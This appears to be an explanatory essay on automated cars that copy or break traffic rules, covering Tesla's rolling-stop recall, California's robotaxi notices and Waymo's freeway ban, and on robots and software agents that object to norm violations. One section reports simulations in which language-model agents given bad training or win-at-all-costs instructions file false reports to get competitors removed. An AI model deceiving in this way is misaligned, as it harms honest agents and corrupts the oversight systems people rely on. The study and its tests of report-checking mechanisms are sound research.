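In October 2020 the carmaker Tesla released software designed to let cars roll through stop signs, as drivers commonly do. The software was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person in the driver's seat supervises. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published Tesla's description of the software in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

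The software could take a car through an all-way stop, an intersection where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. It did this only if the driver had switched the function on, the car was approaching at below 5.6 mph, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed a good enough view and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

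Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and decided on 20 January to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla planned to update their software over the air from early February, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Pressure from the regulator probably led to the decision, although the report describes it as voluntary. Consumer Reports noted that the recall came the day after the second meeting, and Tesla had kept the function for 15 months before that.

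The report lists 100% of the recalled cars as having the defect, because they were all working as Tesla had designed them to. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, still called the function a safety-related defect. American recall law thus let the regulator treat a deliberate breach of a traffic rule as an engineering fault.

Tesla said it knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports connected with the rolling stops. If so, the cars had made them for 15 months without a recorded complaint from the people on the road. A car that learned only from other drivers' reactions would have received no signal to change its behaviour.

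### Should a car do what its neighbours do?

The best argument for copying other drivers is that it makes a car predictable. Suppose a driver is following another car towards a stop sign at 10 mph and spends a second and a half looking sideways for cross traffic. In that time the driver travels about seven metres, and may hit the car in front if it stops instead of rolling through as most cars do.

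This argument hardly supports Tesla's version, though. The function worked only when the car detected no relevant moving cars nearby. If a car close behind counted as relevant, the function would not have operated when there was a driver there to surprise. If it didn't count, only the driver behind benefited. The occupants saved very little time. At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, slowing from 5.6 mph to a standstill and speeding up again takes about 1.25 seconds longer than rolling the same distance.

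Those conditions also depended on what the car had detected. If the sensors had missed a pedestrian, the car could still have made a rolling stop. A full stop gives the car more time to detect the pedestrian and gives the pedestrian a chance to get out of the way.

The argument against copying human drivers is that a car that repeats a violation makes it more common. Suppose 15% of drivers stop fully and automated cars replace a fifth of the traffic. The share of full stops rises to 32% if those cars always stop and falls to 12% if they always roll. The indirect effect could be larger, because people tend to infer approval from what is common, and developers who train later cars on recorded traffic would have more rolling stops in their data. Nobody has measured how much human drivers copy automated cars at stop signs, so the size of the indirect effect is unknown.

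Copying common practice would be easier to defend if the law changed first. Some American states let cyclists treat a stop sign as a sign to give way. Planetizen (2024) describes research at Oregon State University that found these laws did not lead cyclists or drivers to behave unsafely. That result doesn't carry over to cars, which are much heavier. But when legislators change a rule, everyone at the intersection can learn what to expect. Tesla changed how some cars behaved without a change in the law.

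Cars that strictly obey the law can have problems too. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, kept its cars to the posted limit when it began carrying passengers on Los Angeles freeways. In FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, an early passenger says the car stayed mostly in the right-hand lanes and never exceeded 65 mph. The passenger gave the ride a B-plus and wished it had been faster. Other motorists may be less patient, since half of the drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey thought it safer to keep pace with traffic than to obey the limit.

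There is little evidence that strictness does serious harm. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Those figures would be hard to achieve if obeying the rules often provoked dangerous collisions. But they can't isolate the effect of strictness, because Waymo's cars also avoid the crashes that human drivers have when drunk or tired. The figures also exclude collisions that injure nobody, which include many bumps from behind at stop signs.

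On balance, a full stop seems right for an automated car. Braking early and gently would warn the driver behind and remove most of the surprise without breaking the rule. Speed is a harder case, because a car that keeps to the limit in faster traffic remains an obstacle for the whole journey. To weigh one norm against another, as Malle's care robot does, the car would need to estimate how strongly drivers object to slow cars, which it could not learn from the speed limit or traffic speeds alone.

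### Tickets without a driver

When Tesla's software rolled through a stop sign, police could still ticket the person behind the wheel, but a driverless taxi has no driver to ticket. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* describes how police in San Bruno, California, faced this problem in late 2025, when they stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn. The police explained that their citation books had no box for "robot", so they reported the "glitch" to a company representative through the car's speakers and let the car go.

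Parking tickets are simpler because the registered owner pays them, whoever parked the car. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by mid-July 2026. The fleet also grew, so each car may not have parked any worse. The fines have averaged about $115 since the start of 2025. One stretch of road near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets. A driver paying those fines would surely have found somewhere else to stop, but a large company can treat them as the price of a convenient parking space. Waymo says it is working to improve its cars' parking.

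For moving violations, California created a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. An earlier version of the bill would have held manufacturers liable for their cars' traffic violations, and the Judicial Council of California opposed it in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024). According to Mission Local, the bill's sponsor, Phil Ting, replaced the citations with notices after consulting the council and the highway patrol. Critics complained that driverless-car companies would continue to get more lenient treatment than human drivers.

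Police have been able to issue the notices since 1 July 2026. Under *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), an officer who sees an apparent violation records the car's licence plate and what happened, when and where. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.

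A notice brings no fine and no points on a licence. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a notice also doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024) said the DMV would use the notices it collected to track safety and adjust companies' permits. But as FOX 11's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* points out, the law sets no penalty for repeated notices. Although the system is in force, a company therefore can't predict what its tenth or hundredth notice will lead to.

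Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Popular Science that the approach resembles the regulation of power plants. A plant that pollutes more than its permit allows receives a notice of violation and may eventually lose the permit, while a resident who pollutes a backyard gets a citation.

Even weak notices give a fleet operator more reason to make its cars stop fully than tickets give an individual driver. Suppose police record one rolling stop in 10,000, and each car makes 20 a day. A human driver would get a ticket about every 500 days. A company with 1,000 cars would receive two notices a day, all counting towards the same permit, and the practice would quickly become visible. Waymo has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

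### The freeway bar of November 2026

The DMV can also restrict a permit without waiting for notices to accumulate. Its rules let it limit a fleet's size, hours or roads, with immediate effect if the DMV finds an imminent hazard. On 11 November 2026, it used this power to bar Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California.

Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars conducting a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports that one officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents and no vehicles collided.

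Waymo had already paused freeway rides in the spring after similar incidents in which its cars entered construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), states that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

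Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It still operates on city streets and tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The ban in California will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

On 30 November Waymo announced two further recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), there were eleven incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

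In the traffic break, the officers demanded that drivers stay back, and the video that Maxwell describes shows the Waymo speeding past other traffic before it reached the officers. A car that matched its neighbours' speed would probably have done better, even if it didn't understand what the officers wanted. So although copying other drivers at an empty stop sign leads a car to break the law, an automated car shouldn't ignore common behaviour just because it is sometimes illegal.

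### Which sanctions reach the car

A human driver who gets a ticket pays the fine and decides how to drive the next day. With a driverless taxi, the company pays, engineers change the software and the individual car may not register the sanction at all. Maxwell reports that one Waymo drove through San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen. The available responses reach different targets:

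| Response | What it reaches | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Parking ticket | The company | The company's costs |
| Notice of noncompliance | The company and the DMV | The permit, if notices accumulate |
| Freeway bar | The permit | Where all the company's cars drive |
| Recall | The software | How all the cars drive |
| Officer's hand signal | One car | What it does at that moment |
| Horn or angry gesture | One car | Nothing, unless the software responds |

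A Waymo spokesperson has said that the company applies feedback to its entire fleet, whereas human drivers learn only from their own experience. This is an advantage, and Tesla's recall shows that it can work quickly when engineers only have to switch something off, but adding new behaviour takes longer. The second of Waymo's November recalls followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled, then lost sight of the officer behind cross traffic, moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished in early November, about six months after the crash.

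The car had received the officer's demand but acted as if it had lapsed before the officer withdrew it. Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing lights and then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. An automated car has to keep following a demand when nobody is visibly repeating it, and also recognize what ends it.

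Horns are more ambiguous than hand signals, because other drivers sometimes use them to demand a violation. Suppose a car that always obeys stop signs halts at 50 empty intersections a day with another driver behind it, and 2% of those drivers honk. It would be honked at about once a day for obeying the law. If the police recorded one rolling stop in 10,000, a car that rolled through instead would hear from them only about every 200 days. A car that learned by counting sanctions would soon start rolling through. To avoid this, it would have to identify who is objecting and whether that person, like an officer waving cars through a stop sign but unlike an impatient driver, has the authority to change the rule.

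## Robots and software agents that object to violations

If an automated car honked at a driver for rolling through a stop sign, the driver could ask who was objecting and with what authority. Researchers have built machines that object to violations, mostly robots that respond to an insult or an improper request and software agents that report one another.

In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) describe a full enforcer as an agent that detects an act covered by a norm, judges the act and picks a sanction, applies the sanction, later checks whether it worked, and revises the rules if necessary. In their example program, an agent, Alice, owes a fine if she misses a deadline, unless she has an emergency. Another agent, Bob, must apply the fine within two seconds or the system removes him. The robots in the experiments below only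 apply the sanction, because the researchers chose both the violation and the robot's response in advance.

### When a robot fails to object

A robot can weaken a norm by accident. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) showed 58 online participants a video of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. Half saw a man ask the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot ask whether he meant the one on the left or the right. The others saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer.

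Before the exchange, participants thought it wrong for the robot to knock over a computer, with an average rating of about 2 on a scale from 1 (impermissible) to 7 (permissible). Afterwards, those who had seen the robot ask which computer to knock over rated it as more permissible, and their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the other group's. Those who had seen the robot ask also came to think that the robot itself considered it more permissible.

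This happens because engineers typically build these systems to ask a clarifying question as soon as the software finds an ambiguity, before any other component checks whether the act is allowed. A robot that would never knock over a computer may therefore still ask which computer it should knock over.

However, the man's request alone may have caused the change, since somebody who works in the laboratory might know that the computer is broken. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to keep the request the same and vary the robot's reply. Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015), in *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, used this kind of design with 57 teams and 114 participants. During a problem-solving task, teams experienced either a personal attack or a negative remark about the task, and the robot either tried to repair the damage or did not. After a personal attack, the robot's intervention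 made teams more aware of the conflict.

A robot that refuses a man's request to knock over a computer is complying with a norm. If it also tells him he shouldn't have asked, it is objecting, which makes a demand of him.

### Answering an insult

Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) tested three ways for a robot to reply to an insult in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*. They showed 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 a video in which a robot with a female face and voice encouraged two young people, and girls in particular, to study robotics. One of the two, a young man, insulted the robot. It then either said "I won't respond to that", argued that mixed teams make better robots, or insulted him back.

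Girls found the robot most credible when it argued and least credible when it declined to respond, while boys found it about equally credible in all three versions. Boys who saw the robot argue became slightly less inclined to think that girls find computer science harder, from 1.66 to 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 4. Girls who saw the robot return the insult lost some interest in learning about robotics (from 2.42 to 2.00).

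The change in the boys' opinion may not be real, because the researchers compared four measures before and after the video in six groups and could expect about one significant difference by chance. Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults in the United States, Sweden and Japan (*Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*) and found no meaningful change in such opinions. The adults did find the robot more credible when it argued than when it declined to respond. It was unclear whether returning the insult helped or hurt its credibility.

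A robot that objects may gain credibility with onlookers without changing what they think. Neither study can show whether objecting would change the behaviour of the person who insulted the robot, since that person was an actor.

The adults also chose the best kind of reply from four options, none of which was a reasoned argument. In every country the most popular choice was to show understanding without apologising. About a quarter of the Japanese participants preferred an understanding reply with an apology, but no woman in Sweden or the United States chose that. A company that sold the same robot in all three countries might have to vary how the robot objects, even if people everywhere found the insult equally unacceptable.

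### How harsh should an objection be?

Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, showed 200 people online short videos in which someone made an improper request of a robot while a teammate was out of the room. The requests were to tamper with payment codes, cheat at a task, bully the teammate or play a prank. The robot objected in one of four ways, which participants rated from 1 to 7. In the last column, 4 means that the harshness matched the offence, and lower numbers mean that the reply was too polite:

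| Kind of objection | Appropriate | Effective | Harshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 | 3.75 |
| Direct, formal and polite | 6.14 | 5.13 | 2.90 |
| Friendly and informal | 5.24 | 4.63 | 3.39 |
| Vague hint | 5.14 | 4.05 | 3.35 |

In an earlier version, 31 students sat at a table with the actual robot, and they also favoured the two direct kinds. This makes it less likely that people prefer directness only when they watch a robot on a screen.

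Participants considered the formal reply the most appropriate, although they also thought it the most over-polite for the offence. They may accept less harshness from a robot than they think an offender deserves. Mott and colleagues recommend that robots match the harshness of a reply to the offence but always stay direct. The advice to match harshness fits the finding that replies to payment fraud seemed much too polite on average (2.83) and replies to the prank about right (3.88). But a robot that chose replies only by how well they matched the offence would be blunt more often than people seem to want.

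Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, tried to write the trade-off as a formula. Let *a* be the actual severity of the violation, *b* the severity that an observer believes it has, and *c* the severity that the robot's reply conveys. For each observer, including the offender, the reply has a moral value of

|*a* − *b*| − |*a* − *c*|,

which is positive if the reply is closer to the truth than the observer's own belief. The robot adds these up and subtracts the offender's embarrassment. For each observer, that is how much the reply embarrasses the offender, multiplied by how much the offender cares about that person's opinion.

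Suppose a remark has a severity of 8 out of 10. The offender thinks it was a 2, and a colleague who heard it thinks it was a 6. A blunt reply conveys a severity of 8 and causes 5 points of embarrassment in front of the colleague, while a mild reply conveys 5 and causes 1 point. The blunt reply scores 6 + 2 − 5 = 3, and the mild one scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the robot should be blunt. If three more people are present who already know that the remark was an 8, and the offender cares equally about their opinions, the blunt reply scores −12 and the mild one −11, so the robot should be mild.

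It might do even better by keeping quiet. Silence scores 0 if it conveys nothing, but −32 if everybody takes it to mean the remark was harmless. As with the silent queues in New York, much depends on how people interpret the silence.

In the formula, *b* does not depend on what the robot says, so it adds the same amount to the score of every reply. The robot would therefore choose the same reply whether everyone already agreed about the remark or nobody did. The formula assumes that observers adopt whatever severity the robot conveys, which real people often won't.

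Wen and Williams call the formula naive and use it mainly to show what it leaves out. Embarrassment probably doesn't grow in proportion to the crowd, since ten extra witnesses matter more when there were two than when there were 102. The victim may not want a robot to speak for them. Some embarrassment might also benefit the offender, but a robot that took this into account could start looking for people to shame.

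Severity, *a*, is the hardest quantity to supply. The formula treats it as a fact, but for a social norm it depends on how strongly a community objects. People in the same room may disagree about how severe a violation is, and the robot would have to learn their views before it could work out a proportionate reply.

### Hints instead of penalties

In human company, much enforcement consists of coldness or a quiet word. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, compared such methods in a simulated pandemic. A hundred reinforcement-learning agents moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic, and healthy agents did not want infected ones in public places. In four of the five societies, they could force an agent that looked ill to go home. Three of those societies used fewer such penalties and added another form of communication:

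| Society | % healthy at the end | % dead | % vaccinated | % of infected staying home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 46 | 41 | 82 | 61 |
| Penalties | 78 | 20 | 37 | 96 |
| Penalties and warnings | 76 | 21 | 35 | 95 |
| Penalties and shows of emotion | 67 | 29 | 33 | 95 |
| Penalties and hints | 98 | 2 | 94 | 99 |

Tzeng and colleagues found that the society with hints did best by a wide margin. This may be because agents learn better from two signals than from one, and may have little to do with the subtlety of hints. A hint gave the receiver an immediate emotional reward or loss, and was also evidence that a penalty might follow. Warnings supplied only the evidence and shows of emotion only the reward or loss, and neither helped much alone.

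The hints also could not have improved compliance with the rule much, since at least 95% of infected agents stayed at home in every society with penalties. The largest difference was in vaccination, which no rule required but which the agents apparently learned was beneficial.

It would be risky to conclude that robots should hint, because the simulated agents were always honest and could always interpret one another's communications. People, by contrast, rated the vague hint as a robot's least effective objection, and one of Mott's participants complained that such replies left it unclear whether the robot had said yes or no.

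### Agents that report their rivals

Competing agents have a reason to accuse one another falsely. The simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* include language-model agents that advertise products on social media, run competing chatbot services or share a fishery. Any agent can report another, and an agent that the system removes earns nothing afterwards.

Half the agents were meant to comply, and the rest were copies that the researchers had either trained on bad advice and insecure code or instructed to win at all costs. The training data didn't involve reporting, yet these copies filed many false reports against competitors in the advertising and chatbot simulations. When every report led to removal, compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as violators.

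In the fishery, the same trained agents mostly reported accurately. An agent that overfishes leaves fewer fish for the others, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offender. Agents instructed to win aggressively filed so many false reports that few agents remained after three rounds.

The researchers compared five ways of handling reports:

- *Naive* removes every agent that somebody reports.
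- *Checked* has a small language model examine each report first.
- *Backfire* also removes the reporter if the check fails.
- *RepVote* gives more weight to agents whose earlier reports proved accurate.
- *EscRepVote* does the same, but counts each further false report by an agent more heavily than the one before.

They scored each mechanism by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents, with 1 meaning no better than chance. The first three columns are for the agents trained on bad data, and the last gives each mechanism's lowest score in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent:

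| Mechanism | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did very well against agents explicitly instructed to misuse the reports, scoring up to 6.83. But it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose accurate report the checker had wrongly rejected. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight of them it needed less checking than Checked.

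In RepVote, an agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports has a reliability of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. The system checks an accused agent once the reliabilities of those reporting it add up to 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. An agent with ten accurate and ten false reports still has a reliability of 0.52. EscRepVote reduces this by counting *f* false reports as *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). If *k* is 3, the same agent's reliability falls to 0.07.

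The escalation could become a problem in a system that runs for a long time. An honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten has a reliability of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000. After 1,000 reports, it would take 12 such agents to trigger one check. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so the problem could hardly show up in the results. The designers could avoid it by letting old mistakes expire.

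### Whose demand is it?

The rules in these simulations came from outside the group, adapted by the researchers from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. A language model decided what counted as a violation, and a report was "accurate" if it agreed with that model, whether or not the other agents minded the violation.

Robots will often be in the same position. Suppose a café robot sends one customer to the back of the line and tells another, who has spent an hour over one cup of coffee, to leave. Customers require each other to wait in line, but perhaps only the owner wants people to leave after an hour. If the robot would keep objecting to something after customers had stopped minding it, the robot is expressing the owner's demand.

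A café owner may well be entitled to demand that customers leave after an hour. But a robot enforcing that limit would mislead a customer by saying "people don't stay that long here" instead of "the café has a one-hour limit". The customer might believe that everyone thinks this and repeat it to somebody else. The owner's rule could then become a real norm even though the customers never wanted it.

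Somebody who challenges a queue-jumper usually has *standing*, a recognised right to hold the other person to the rule, because they are waiting too and others could challenge them for the same thing. A robot that never waits and can't respond to a complaint lacks that kind of standing, but it can act for someone who has it. If a care-home resident asks a robot to remind visitors to knock, the visitors have the same reason to comply as if the resident had asked them directly.

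Mott and colleagues asked their 200 participants an open question about what else they would want to know before judging the robot. Without prompting, 17 raised the robot's power to enforce its designers' norms, and 16 asked about its authority over the workers. About 15 mentioned its creators' values or biases, and about 20 mentioned its data collection.

### Mistakes, bias and consent

Even an accurate robot could rebuke many innocent people. Suppose 10,000 people pass it each day and 1% break a rule. If it detects 95% of violators and wrongly accuses 2% of everyone else, it will make 95 correct objections and 198 mistaken ones each day. The robot would need to let uncertain cases go, as a person can, far more often than its error rate suggests.

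People rebuked by a robot might not argue with it. Williams (2023), in *Voice in the Machine*, warns that people are more likely to listen to a talking robot even when it is not trustworthy or competent. If the robot misread one group's behaviour more often than another's, it would rebuke that group more often, and a newcomer who watched could conclude that the rule applied mainly to that group. Every robot with the same software would repeat the error, though engineers could correct it in all of them at once.

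Consent is easiest to arrange between machines. Companies could agree on rules for their delivery robots before sending them into a building, including how to report violations and how to appeal. A customer who dislikes a café's robot can go elsewhere, but a pupil, patient or employee often can't. A robot that objects must also watch people and perhaps remember what they did. Mott and colleagues argue that this monitoring may sometimes do more harm than the objection does good, and they worry particularly about companion robots for adolescents. Wen and Williams also warn against robots that become "norm policing" machines.

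### Should machines enforce norms or only follow them?

The best reason to let machines enforce norms is that people often keep quiet about things they mind, because they fear retaliation or hope that someone else will speak. A robot doesn't fear retaliation, and its maker can accept a short delay to its work, so it could help with the free-rider problem in Axelrod's game. It could also support an outnumbered victim. Staying out of the matter isn't always neutral, because people may take a robot's apparent willingness as permission, as Jackson and Williams's experiment suggests.

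A machine that can object easily may object too often. Passengers in Athens objected to about 4% of littering. A robot that objected every time would impose a stricter rule than the one those passengers live under, even if it had correctly learned that they dislike litter. People might also come to leave all the objecting to the robot and be out of practice when it was absent or wrong.

A robot that follows norms but doesn't object when others break them avoids most of these dangers. It still adds to the number of those who wait their turn or keep a doorway clear, and it doesn't need to identify or remember offenders. It can also refuse improper requests, provided that it checks whether a request is acceptable before asking for details.

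The case for enforcement is stronger among software agents or delivery robots, because their owners can consent in advance and no machine has to rebuke a person in public. The results with EscRepVote suggest that such a system needs to check accusations and keep track of who makes them.

Around people, it seems best for a robot to follow social norms itself, refuse to take part in wrongdoing, and object mainly when somebody with standing has asked it to or when a violation directly interferes with its work. It should say whose rule it is applying and let the person answer. A delivery robot could reasonably ask someone to move a suitcase that blocks its path. If it sees the same person drop a tissue, it should usually leave the matter to the people nearby.
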